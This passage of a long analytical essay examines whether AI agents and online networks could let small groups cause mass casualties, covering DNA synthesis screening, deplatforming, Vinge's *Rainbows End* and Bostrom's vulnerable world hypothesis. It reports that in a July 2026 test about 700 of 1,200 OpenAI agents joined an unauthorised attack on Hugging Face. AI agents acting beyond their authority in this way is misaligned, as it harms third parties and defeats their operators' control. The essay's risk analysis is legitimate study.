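The clearest change is at the specialised tier. In computer work, one person can now assign research, programming and writing to agents without finding a specialist for each. Agents can also provide some features of the highest tier, because a user can run many copies at once and keep all their records.

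AI agents don't provide every feature of the tiers between an individual and an institution. A person with 100 agents may be able to do as much work in parallel as an institution but have no experienced colleague who can tell when all 100 are pursuing a bad idea. Counting the agents as employees would exaggerate what the person can do.

The tiers also describe people before they receive AI help. One of Zhang's example profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher with access to a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000. She would be in the lowest tier for organisational capacity because she works alone. If AI agents did the work of several assistants, she would stay in that tier, even though she might perform some tasks like a larger group. Zhang recommends specifying such starting conditions so that researchers can measure what AI adds.

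Money can partly replace recruits in this arrangement. Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, which found that models succeed at more cyber tasks when given more computation. A small actor could increase its capacity by paying for more computing time instead of finding another accomplice. This would avoid the risk of the accomplice talking, but payments and computer use leave records.

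### When agents work together

AI agents can coordinate with each other as well as with the person who uses them. In July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, according to an investigation METR published that August. METR found that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during the test.

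This is strong evidence that a large group of agents can act together on a digital task, but weaker evidence about what a small actor could achieve, because OpenAI supplied the models and computing power. The agents also acted outside their authority, so a criminal who gave a large group of agents a secret project would risk them revealing it, wasting money or attacking a target he had not chosen.

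A group of agents is also less diverse than a group of people if all its members are copies of the same model. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake 20% of the time. If five copies erred independently, all five would make the mistake only 0.03% of the time. If the same flaw causes the mistake in every copy, all five make it together 20% of the time, and their agreement gives false reassurance. Different models can check each other better, but they may have learned the same mistakes from similar training material.

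### What agents still lack in the physical world

Groups of AI agents can plan, calculate and write programs, but they need people or machines to do physical work for them.

Some laboratories already connect AI systems to robots. Kempkey and colleagues describe systems that can plan chemical experiments, run them on robotic equipment and use the results to improve the next attempt. This could eventually reduce the need for people with practical laboratory skills. But somebody still has to buy and maintain the equipment, provide materials and deal with problems the robots can't handle. A small group without its own laboratory would have to use someone else's, and the owner could notice the work or refuse to allow it.

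Kempkey and colleagues consider AI agents least capable at the final stage of an attack. Agents currently can't get past checks on chemical purchases or strong physical security by themselves, and they can't put a weapon in place. These barriers may weaken as AI gains access to more robots and purchasing systems, but a system that succeeds in a laboratory may still fail against people who are trying to stop it.

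AI agents might hire people online for physical jobs, but Russia's trouble with its recruited saboteurs suggests that this can be hard even for a state. An agent would also struggle to judge whether a distant stranger had done the job properly. Every person it hired would bring back some of the risk of leaks that the group had avoided by using AI.

In a project that could kill millions, AI may replace the people who search, calculate and write long before it replaces those who obtain materials, work in a laboratory and test the result. A lone person could then start many more projects than before but still fail at the same physical steps. An experienced group with a working laboratory would have fewer of those steps left.

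## How the same tools help defenders

The people who want to stop such a group far outnumber it and can use the same networks. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) asked whether their numbers could protect civilisation. Almost every new technology gives his small minority of Breakers more power, but networks might let tens of millions or even billions of ordinary people cooperate, which he called "broad populism". People would take part because they quickly got something back, such as an answer to a question. Vinge thought only a movement this broad might combine a view of the whole with enough attention to detail to give the Makers an edge.

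His example is Wikipedia. Around 2000 he would have predicted that vandals would cripple anything like it. Ten years later he found its success remarkable, though he still called it "a story in progress".

### Do the Makers have the advantage?

Destroying something is usually easier than making it, but this matters less when the damage is easy to repair. A Wikipedia vandal can delete a long article in seconds, and any reader can restore the old version almost as quickly. The crowd in the Shredder Challenge also had backups, but its members became discouraged. Repair therefore has to be easy, and people have to keep doing it. Wikipedia's survival is good evidence about protecting information but weak evidence about preventing mass killing, because deaths cannot be undone.

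Makers outnumber Breakers, but this helps only if a plot gives outsiders something to notice. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of noticing a plot and reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With 10,000 people it is over 99.99%. A large crowd also makes many mistakes. If ten million people are watching and one in 10,000 files a mistaken report each year, the police receive 1,000 false alarms a year.

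I find Vinge's remaining premise, that cooperation helps Makers more, the most convincing of the three. Defenders can advertise, use their real names, keep records and take cheats to court. A health agency has nearly all of these advantages, which a criminal version of the balloon hunt would lack. But Vinge also lists gangs and al-Qaeda among the groups that could use these networks, though he expected such groups to suffer from infiltration, hijacking and misinformation. He also warned that mass cooperation within one large country could turn into dangerous nationalism.

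### Collective intelligence as infrastructure

*Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) proposes a research programme based on a similar hope. It compares society to a tightrope walker, who may gain more from a balancing pole than from predictions of the next gust of wind. Yang and Sandberg think groups that make better decisions would cope better with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers.

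Yang and Sandberg draw on several findings about groups. Groups with varied knowledge often do better than groups whose members all know the same things. People who copy each other can lose the independent information that makes a crowd useful. In one experiment, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change a convention everyone else had followed. Yang and Sandberg also rely on the collective intelligence factor, which they treat as more settled than it is.

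They recommend, among other things, combining many people's forecasts through prediction markets and tournaments, sharing data openly during a crisis, and choosing diverse, socially perceptive groups in which everyone has a say. They also value collective memory, such as the old stones in Japan that remind people of past tsunamis. In one experiment, a prediction market was more accurate than extrapolation from past trends at forecasting rates of epidemic disease. This is encouraging, though extrapolation is an easy baseline to beat.

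The main objection is that most of the experiments used routine tasks, such as brainstorming or medical diagnosis. Yang and Sandberg accept this and say researchers still need to test whether the same factors help in urgent, high-stakes situations. A commenter on Yang's original forum post also found the field scattered and far removed from forecasting research. The later paper partly answers this complaint by discussing forecasting at length. It also concedes that central control may suit the cases that matter most here, where a severe catastrophe must be avoided at all costs.

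### How much sooner a network notices

Yang and Sandberg infer from the balloon hunt and the Tag Challenge that a crowd could quickly find dangerous objects or people carrying a disease. This is a big leap, because a red balloon is easy to recognise, whereas a carrier may not know they are infected. Real emergencies are better evidence of how much time a network can gain.

**Disease.** Doctors and members of the public use ProMED, an email service founded in 1994, to report unusual illnesses, and specialists check the reports. On 10 February 2003 ProMED published a question about rumoured deaths in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. China reported the outbreak, later named SARS, to the World Health Organization (WHO) the next day. On 30 December 2019 ProMED reported unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, one day before the WHO's office in China picked up an official statement and six days before the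 WHO published its first detailed notice. ProMED's reports came between a day and a week before the official ones, but SARS had already been spreading for about three months and COVID-19 for several weeks.

**Open-source investigation.** A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in July 2014. That November, Bellingcat, a new group of amateur online investigators, used public photographs and videos to trace the launcher to a particular Russian brigade. The official international investigation announced the same conclusion three and a half years later, in May 2018, partly because it needed evidence that would stand up in court. Crowds can also be badly wrong, as when Reddit users accused innocent people after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Both of these amateur investigations began after the attack, so they could not have prevented it.

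**Software flaws.** In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a computer took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a backdoor that somebody had hidden in XZ Utils, a free program used on many servers. He warned other programmers roughly five weeks after the altered version was released, before most servers had installed it. Heartbleed, an accidental flaw in a widely used encryption program, stayed in public code for two years before anyone reported it. Anyone could inspect the code of both programs, so openness alone doesn't guarantee early detection.

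The XZ case also shows a weakness of open projects. The culprit, who used the name Jia Tan, spent over two years earning the trust of the program's volunteer maintainer. Warnings also help only if people act on them. In 2017 thieves stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw that Equifax had not fixed, although a remedy had been public for two months.

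Networks can also help during an attack. On September 11, passengers on the fourth hijacked plane learned by telephone what had happened to the others. They fought the hijackers little more than an hour after the first crash, and the plane came down in a field instead of hitting its target. Bonabeau and Stephenson (2007), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, call the passengers' revolt the only effective response that day. They argue for planning around such improvisation, and cite the volunteers whose small boats rescued nearly 4,000 people after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when vital official supplies took three days to reach New Orleans. But these are hand-picked successes, and some owed a lot to organisation, such as the evacuation of 7,000 people by an ambulance company with 200 vehicles.

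### Removing extremist networks from platforms

Defenders can also try to take the tools away from attackers. Europol, the European Union's police agency, organised actions against jihadist networks on Telegram in October 2018 and November 2019. ICSR's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* (2021) compared the two actions using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 channels and groups.

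The 2018 action had only a modest effect. After the 2019 action, jihadist activity on Telegram fell sharply and stayed low, as Telegram kept removing supporters who tried to return.

| | After October 2018 | After November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| New channels created | 12 | 105 |
| Average life of a new channel | 302 days | 14 days |
| Average posts per day in a new channel | 4.6 | 56.8 |

Persistence and the choice of target seem to have mattered more than the number of accounts removed in a day. According to the BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine*, Telegram disabled 3,276 accounts and bots on a single day in December 2018, more than on a comparable day of the 2019 action. The 2019 action did far more damage because it hit the network that distributed Islamic State's official propaganda. It also coincided with offline police work, so the ICSR comparison can't isolate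 the effect of the removals.

CyberScoop reports that some supporters moved elsewhere, trying small messaging services and even chat software made for blockchain developers, which Europol saw as a sign of desperation. Others stayed, and GNET (2020) found that Islamic State supporters still had a presence on Telegram nearly half a year later.

Newer studies of other communities report mixed results. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) notes that bans reduce hate speech on the platform that imposes them, but that waves of users then arrived at Voat, a site with looser rules. The first wave, in 2015, crashed Voat's servers. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) cautions that talk of moving and activity on the new site don't always rise together, and its data can't show whether particular people moved.

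Banning online communities may lead some members to leave a fringe movement altogether. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) examined a support forum for people leaving misogynist online communities. When Reddit banned such communities, the number of newcomers to the forum rose by 174% after one ban and by 32% after another. These percentages don't measure what share of the banned communities' members sought help.

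Recovery can also be temporary. *From Fortress to Grift-Shop* followed 237 QAnon conspiracy theory channels on Telegram from 2021 to 2026. The channels drew together quickly after other platforms banned the movement, but by 2025 the largest connected cluster had shrunk from all active channels to 32% of them. The movement might have fragmented even without the bans. Criminals with something to sell seem to recover better. Telegram blocked over 43 million channels and groups in 2025, but the same criminals often returned within days, according to an article in The Hacker News (2026) based on a security company's research.

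None of these studies measured attacks. In the imitation model, cutting the average number of further attacks each attack inspires from 0.9 to 0.8 would halve the total, from ten to five, so even a modest loss of reach could matter. Removal does much less against five plotters who have already met, and it may deprive the police of a place to watch them.

### Controls on materials and services

A control on a material makes one step harder for every group that needs it, whether the group is one person, a sect led by a guru or a network of strangers. It works without anyone having to find the group first. This is valuable because the hardest step in an attack limits the attacker most.

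The leading example is the screening of synthetic DNA, which biologists order from specialist companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a company compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and fulfils, delays or refuses the order. Many large companies screen orders voluntarily, but others don't.

A group's organisation matters again if its members split up their DNA orders. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, warns that a plotter could spread orders among suppliers so that no supplier sees the full set, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. The usual answer is to keep records that investigators can combine. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which researchers and former White House officials signed in June, calls for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. The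 text reposted by HEAL Security argues that records would let investigators trace a threat even when no single order looks alarming. But tracing may come too late to prevent an attack unless somebody compares the records while orders are still arriving.

Dividing orders also exposes more people. If five members each have a 10% chance of failing a customer check, there is a 41% chance that at least one fails.

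#### The rules in 2026

American guidance on screening was voluntary when it first appeared in 2010. The government made screening a condition of federal research funding in a 2024 framework, but an executive order of May 2025 called for a replacement. It arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of a security non-profit, describes its main requirements:

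- Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
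- Violators can lose their funding and remain ineligible for up to five years.

Reporting is an important part of the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Suppose suppliers catch nine dangerous orders in ten. If they only refuse those orders, a person who tries three suppliers has a 27% chance of success. If the first refusal reliably brings the police, that chance falls to 10%, however many suppliers there are.

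The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. Bills to extend screening are pending in both houses of Congress. The Senate bill would cover every supplier that sells to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NIST may also lack the money to carry out its role. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA.

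Suppliers abroad are another gap in screening. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. In January 2026 the advocacy group ARI reported that the European Commission had included screening in a proposed biotechnology law and that Britain would consider making it mandatory. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards anyway to keep their American customers.

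A few careless suppliers can undo much of the benefit of screening. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80% did so perfectly, a plotter who chose a supplier at random would fail 80% of the time, but one who knew which companies didn't screen would never fail. So they also want to keep plotters uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

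### When defenders must stop every attempt

ChinaTalk observes that a safeguard can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically once. The chance of such a failure rises with the number of attempts. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt gets through, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Attempts | Defenders stop 90% | Defenders stop 99% | Defenders stop 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
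| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Imperfect safeguards can therefore work well against ten attempts a century, but not against a thousand. Reducing the number of people who try helps as much as improving the safeguards.

How much harm defenders can prevent after a successful attack also varies. A bomb or a poison in a crowded place does most of its harm before anyone can respond, so each one that defenders miss may kill many people, perhaps thousands. But the harm stops there, and society survives. With attacks on infrastructure, defenders can prevent a collapse without stopping every saboteur, as long as they repair the damage quickly.

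A disease that spreads from person to person could kill millions, and detecting it early can be very valuable. If cases double every five days, a response that starts 15 days sooner faces one-eighth as many cases. A six-day lead reduces the number by 56%, and a one-day lead like ProMED's by only 13%. Even a long lead doesn't help if nobody has a way to slow the disease.

Defenders would have to stop every attempt if a harm spread by itself and no response could contain it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his case for preventive policing on technologies that would let many people cause such destruction. Whether a particular disease could be contained depends partly on the state of medicine when it appears. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would also save lives in a natural pandemic.

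## How novels have depicted such groups

Novelists described strangers using networks to attack and defend years before ransomware and sabotage arranged on Telegram made the idea familiar. The most detailed account is *Rainbows End*, a 2006 thriller by Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science until 2000 (Locus, *Vernor Vinge*, 2008). The novel is set in San Diego in about 2025. Its characters wear computers in their clothes and displays in their contact lenses, so they can consult an expert or join a distant group at any moment.

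### Cheap weapons in *Rainbows End*

In the novel's history, only a couple of countries in the twentieth century could destroy the world. Ethnic hate groups gained the means of mass killing in the 2010s, and by the time of the story cults and small criminal gangs can get them too. A cult called New Sunrise has already released an engineered plague. Many people think the world is becoming safer because no city has been lost for more than five years. Yudkowsky's law of mad science describes a similar trend, but in the IQ needed to cause destruction rather than the price.

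In Vinge's novel, expert advice costs almost nothing, but access to the laboratories needed to develop a biological weapon is scarce. When three intelligence officers approach a fixer for hire, it tells them that "answer boards", where people can find experts, would be a thousand times cheaper. They reply that they need to run experiments, which requires control of a large laboratory, and only a few laboratories in the world are advanced enough. The Los Angeles Review of Books makes the route sound easier, describing it as finding experts on the answer boards and then hiring an automated laboratory.

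Vinge doesn't explain how a cult learned to make a plague. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, but its biological programme failed completely.

### People who serve a plan they don't know

The three officers are Günberk Braun of the European Union, Keiko Mitsuri of Japan and Alfred Vaz of India. They have found signs of a weapon that combines a harmless infection with a broadcast image to control what people do. They suspect a laboratory in San Diego, so they hire the fixer, who appears as a cartoon rabbit, to arrange a break-in that nobody can trace to them. Braun and Mitsuri don't know that Vaz is developing the weapon himself. He believes humanity will destroy itself unless somebody controls it.

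Almost everyone below him misunderstands the job.

| Participant | What they think they are doing | What they are helping to do |
|---|---|---|
| Juan, a schoolboy | Earning money by befriending older classmates | Find recruits for the break-in |
| Juan's teacher, who hires him while disguised as a dinosaur in a game | Giving a struggling pupil some paid work | The same |
| Tommie Parker, a retired professor | Leading a protest against the destruction of library books | Get into the laboratory |
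| Laboratory staff | Fighting a mock battle for a fantasy world | Leave the laboratory almost empty |
| Braun and Mitsuri | Investigating a weapon | Hide who is making it |

People can't reveal an aim they don't know, and the London arsonists didn't know they were working for Russia. But people who don't know an aim also have no loyalty to it. Just before Parker's party loses its connection, the rabbit sends them a document explaining what Vaz is doing and how to stop him. Some of Vaz's helpers then turn against him.

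Vinge mostly passes over the difficulty of managing all these people. Somebody has to choose them, instruct them and check their work, and the rabbit does this astonishingly well. The Los Angeles Review of Books treats the rabbit as an AI that emerged from the network, though in the novel Braun and Mitsuri only suspect this. If they are right, the plot illustrates what a superhuman manager could do with ordinary people, and is poor evidence about what ordinary people could organise on their own.

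The Publishers Weekly review of *Rainbows End* fairly calls the elderly academics' plot "somewhat quixotic". Part of Vinge's point is that somebody with a serious project can still make use of people whose own project is foolish.

### Amateurs who detect an epidemic

The novel opens with schoolchildren in Algiers who analyse antibody data from public transport and announce that a respiratory disease is spreading around the Mediterranean. Within three hours, hobbyists in other cities confirm the outbreak and draw maps. The official European disease centre misses it because of a fault in its internal alert system, so its specialists learn about it from the hobbyists.

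But the virus the children found is harmless. The weapon test used a related strain, which the centre had reported correctly five days earlier. The children's discovery helps only indirectly, by embarrassing the authorities into letting Braun reorganise the centre and run practice investigations.

Amateurs also notice that nougat sales surge after an advertisement at a football match. Millions of people discuss it for an afternoon and decide it is a coincidence. This is sensible, because anyone who watches a trillion things should expect about a million one-in-a-million events. Braun's analysts, who can run experiments, spend two more days on the question and find that a different advertisement causes a craving for nougat, but only in people who have had the earlier infection.

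The novel depicts amateur detection more carefully than a plot summary suggests. The crowd quickly notices odd events, and the institution has the patience and authority to find out what they mean. ProMED divides the work similarly.

### Great powers that suppress threats

According to Stoddard's review, three rival superpowers dominate the world of *Rainbows End* (2006): the United States, China, and an alliance of Europe, India and Japan. All three want to stop new weapons from emerging. Governments have built surveillance into legal computer hardware and attacked the few states that refused to cooperate, apparently sometimes with nuclear weapons.

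In the south-western United States alone, about 300,000 of 100 million people interest the authorities because they tinker with hardware. Most are harmless hobbyists or people who cheat on copyright, and picking out the dangerous few remains hard even in a society that can watch almost everything. One of the 300,000, a retired engineer called Xiu Xiang, helps to raise the alarm about the laboratory.

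The system also depends on trusting the people who run it. Mitsuri wants to consult her American contacts, but Vaz persuades her that this would warn the culprits, and the resulting secrecy between allies protects his project. The greatest danger in the novel comes from an official with a state's resources, not from a gang or a cult. This fits Vinge's later argument that states deserve more fear than small groups.

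### Belief circles and analyst pools

In his 2010 talk, Vinge explained the novel's idea of a **belief circle**, an interest group whose members act together in the physical world instead of just talking online. The shared interest could be a game, a religion, a trade or a wish to buy things more cheaply. In the novel, fans of two fantasy worlds fight over a university library with costumes and hundreds of real robots. The crowd is only playing, but when the network fails, a robot crushes a woman's leg and the library nearly collapses.

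An **analyst pool** is a changing set of specialists who advise one person or a small team while events are happening. Vinge suggested that the managers of a nuclear power station might use one. He thought it would need three sets of procedures:

- rules for settling disagreements, like a modern version of *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American handbook for running meetings
- a way to swap groups of specialists in and out quickly
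- a way to share the available specialists among all the teams that want them.

In the novel, this system both succeeds and fails. During the break-in, a team of statisticians notices that some camera images from the laboratory are false. Because the team has been right before, its warning gets priority, and a thousand specialists turn to the same data within about a second.

The failure comes on the American side. About 15% of the country's intelligence analysts are advising a Marine colonel when he loses contact with some of them. One analyst suspects that the enemy has infiltrated the pool, another says the problem is only a broken connection, and the argument paralyses part of the pool. Vaz has already disabled the one manager who might have settled it. Seconds before a launcher sends unknown cargo out of the laboratory, the colonel decides alone to destroy the launcher.

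Stewart Brand's *Vinge's Singular Vision* (MIT Technology Review, 2006) also notes that these swarms of analysts can "collapse into procedural dispute". Stoddard adds that managing them strains even highly skilled people. Their size helps explain why, since the colonel starts the evening with about 1,500 specialists, who form over 1.1 million pairs that might disagree. The group needs a procedure for deciding whose disagreement matters, and Vinge admitted that he had introduced the necessary technologies in the novel with "vague handwaving".

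### Vinge's scheme for classifying groups

Vinge also suggested classifying these groups almost like animals. His list includes how large a group is, how long it lasts, how quickly it can change its goals, how fast it recruits, and whether it steals or kills. He thought its official purpose might be the least important attribute. A group might last for seconds or ten years, and it might have a cell structure in which each member knows the real names of at most two or three others.

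The most useful part may be Vinge's list of forms of governance, which includes "puppetry", where another group is secretly in control. Russia's hired saboteurs look like a loose collection of strangers until their form of governance is recorded. The entry for each group's weaknesses, such as infiltration, hijacking and false information, is also useful, and Vinge expected it to be very long.

The scheme records members' number, location and physical resources, but not their skills or their experience of working together. This is a large gap, because two groups could match on every attribute even if only one of them could complete a difficult project.

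### Stories about a single mechanism

Bruce Sterling's story "Maneki Neko" (1998) depicts a network that assigns small favours. A man's pocket computer tells him to buy coffee for a stranger, and other strangers do favours for him. When an American prosecutor investigates the network, its members make her life miserable through many petty acts. Nobody needs a strong motive, because each act takes so little effort. Sterling leaves out quality control. A badly done favour hardly matters in the story, but the parts of a technical project have to fit together, as the crowd in the Shredder Challenge found.

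Sterling's novel *Distraction* (1998) includes software that sends inflammatory messages about a public figure to mentally unstable people, in the hope that one of them will attack him. This would lead to more attempts without making any attacker more capable. If one recipient in 100,000 acted, a million messages would lead to ten attempts, but nearly a million other recipients could show the message to the police. The sender also couldn't choose the time or the method. The Terrorgram Collective relied less on chance when it coached the Bratislava attacker.

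In *Daemon* (2006), Daniel Suarez imagines a program left behind by a dying game designer. When it detects news of his death, it starts recruiting people and giving them tasks and promotions as if they were playing a game. Police can't arrest the designer because he is dead, but he also can't correct his plan, and Suarez makes him foresee an implausible amount. The program also has to check whether distant recruits have done their work properly. The organisers of the Lithuanian arson sent someone to inspect the result, and police caught her.

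The players in Charles Stross's *Halting State* (2007) think they are pretending to be spies, but their missions are real intelligence work. This device gives people a reason to take part without supporting the hidden purpose, but it leaves out the risk that they will discuss their missions, misunderstand them or get bored. A real parallel is the 2017 killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. The two women who attacked him said they had believed they were filming a television prank. The deception worked for one brief act, but sustaining it through a long project would be much harder.

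Cory Doctorow's novella *Radicalized* (2019) follows an online support forum for men whose insurers have refused to pay for the treatment of seriously ill relatives. Some members turn to violence, and others follow their example. Doctorow makes the motive convincing but says much less about how grieving beginners would become competent attackers. In December 2024 a gunman killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in New York. Prosecutors charged one man, so the case resembles the story more in its target than in how the violence came about.

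In Frank Herbert's *The White Plague* (1982), a brilliant American molecular biologist loses his family to a bomb in Ireland and, working alone, creates and releases a disease that kills women in revenge. He has no accomplices who might talk and no handovers that might fail, but Herbert has to give him every skill the project needs and have him succeed where several state programmes failed. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, he had the support of a government laboratory, which Herbert's character lacks.

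None of these stories explains, step by step, how a loosely connected group could kill millions. Sterling, Suarez, Stross and Doctorow describe in some detail how strangers might work together, but their networks mostly commit harassment, theft, sabotage and killings on a far smaller scale. Herbert depicts a threat to civilisation itself, but no network is involved.

### Plausibility and probability

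Critics disagreed about how realistic *Rainbows End* was. The Los Angeles Review of Books called its world "eerily plausible", citing the arrival of Google Glass and the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. Colin Harvey, reviewing it for Strange Horizons, thought it felt set twenty years too early, because Vinge underestimated how much people resist change. But he was sure much of it would happen eventually.

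The year in which the novel is set has now passed, and Harvey was right about the timing. Few people wear computer displays in their contact lenses, and no known organisation can redirect a thousand human experts within a second. Groups of AI agents, like those in OpenAI's July 2026 test, come closer to doing this. Vinge may have described a useful way of organising work but wrongly assumed that humans would do it.

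Fiction can contribute mainly by describing a mechanism before anyone has seen it, so that readers can ask what it would require and where it would fail. The idea may also influence engineers. Brand notes that William Gibson's "cyberspace" inspired many early internet users, and that fictional virtual worlds influenced real ones.

A novel can't show how likely its plot is, because the author decides which steps succeed. As in the O-ring model, a long chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole, so a reader who finds every chapter believable may still greatly overestimate the chance of the ending. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a simpler one that includes it, although adding detail can only lower a scenario's probability or leave it unchanged.

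## How exercises and thought experiments depict such groups

Like novelists, philosophers and security planners invent attackers and decide what those attackers can do. They usually do this to test an argument or a government's response.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

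Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling some of them the secret, and physics students would eventually have worked it out themselves. Governments might have closed physics departments or confiscated glass, but some people would have hidden a supply. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed even if the authorities had kept control.

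Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger than it is now. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

| Premise | Main objection |
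|---|---|
| Research will eventually produce a weapon that is extremely destructive for how easy it is to use | Destruction may stay difficult, or defences may arrive first |
| A few people will use it at any cost to themselves | Nobody has measured how many, and they may lack the skill |
| Police can't reliably stop every individual or small group | They may be able to stop enough if an attack takes several people or a rare material |
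| States can't reliably make each other cooperate | A power strong enough to make them could become a tyranny |

Bostrom calls the people in the second premise the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks they plausibly number more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He guesses that halving this number would reduce the risk by only 5–10%. A new weapon might let each user kill a million people or a billion, so devastation might take thousands of users or only one. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one.

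He concludes that a general defence would require preventive policing good enough to stop nearly everyone. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. Every country would need something similar, because a single country without it could allow a disaster. This is part of his case for global governance. He adds that such a system would take years to build, but the warning might come only days ahead.

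Surveillance on this scale would also produce many false alarms. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are dangerous and the system wrongly flags one harmless person in 10,000, it will flag 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every dangerous one. Bostrom thinks the public might accept imprisoning innocent people at that ratio after losing several great cities, but it is hard to imagine the public accepting it beforehand.

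In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is moving towards easy destruction and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He also accepts that surveillance could protect despots and that a bad world government might be impossible to remove, and he doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers.

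### What changes if the weapon needs a group

Bostrom also considers weapons that take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If each team could produce only one bulky nuclear device, he thinks most cities would probably escape destruction, although organisations like Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda would become much more dangerous. If each team could instead release a disease that killed billions, he expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

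The number of such teams depends heavily on coordination tools. If all 8,000 willing people could find each other, they could form 1,600 teams of five. Without a network, most would never meet another, so there might be almost no teams.

A team is also easier to detect than an individual, because any member may expose the plan. But even if the police learned of 99% of the 1,600 teams, they would probably miss about 16. The argument for watching everyone is therefore strongest when one person can act alone, and weaker when an attack needs a team and willing people rarely meet.

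The disease example also assumes that semi-skilled people could make the weapon. Aum's trained scientists tried for years and failed, so this assumption needs its own evidence.

### Sotos's model of how long civilisations last

Sotos (2017) expresses a similar worry as a formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. He suggests that astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations because civilisations may destroy themselves with biotechnology before they can colonise other planets.

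Suppose *E* people, groups or states can each end civilisation, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year. The chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is:

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time, by which the chance of survival has fallen to 50%, is about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

In one of Sotos's examples, a million actors each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing disaster. E × P is then 0.001, and the median time to disaster is about 700 years, with a 1% chance of disaster in the first ten. If the number of actors grew by 2% a year, the median would fall to about 135 years.

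Sotos did not measure *P*. To get a rough idea of *E*, he counted about 180,000 scientific authors who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Most of them could not end civilisation, and he says the number who engineer organisms is far smaller. His model assumes that the weapon never fails, so it leaves out the chain of difficult steps in Sandberg and Nelson's model.

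The actors in the formula also decide independently. Sotos allows an actor to be a coalition, but he doesn't examine what happens when people have to form one. Suppose his million people work in 200,000 fixed teams of five. Each person has the same one-in-a-billion chance per year of proposing an attack, but the attack goes ahead only if the other four agree. The median time until an attack goes ahead is then about 700 years divided by the chance that all four agree.

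| Chance that each colleague agrees | Median survival |
|---|---|
| No agreement needed, since each person can act alone | 700 years |
| 90% | 1,100 years |
| 50% | 11,000 years |
| 10% | 7 million years |

Ordinary colleagues would be very unlikely to agree, so needing a team would protect civilisation extremely well. A network that connects like-minded people removes most of this protection. It could also let people with only one of the necessary skills take part. If that raised the number of participants from one million to 100 million, with each colleague 90% likely to agree, the median would fall to about 11 years.

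These figures, like Sotos's, are not forecasts, because all the inputs are invented. They show that his result can change by a factor of more than 10,000 depending on how people find partners, which his model leaves out.

### Who attacks in tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials and discuss how to respond as the organisers reveal an imaginary crisis in stages. In May 2018 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran one called Clade X, in which ten prominent people played American leaders during a pandemic.

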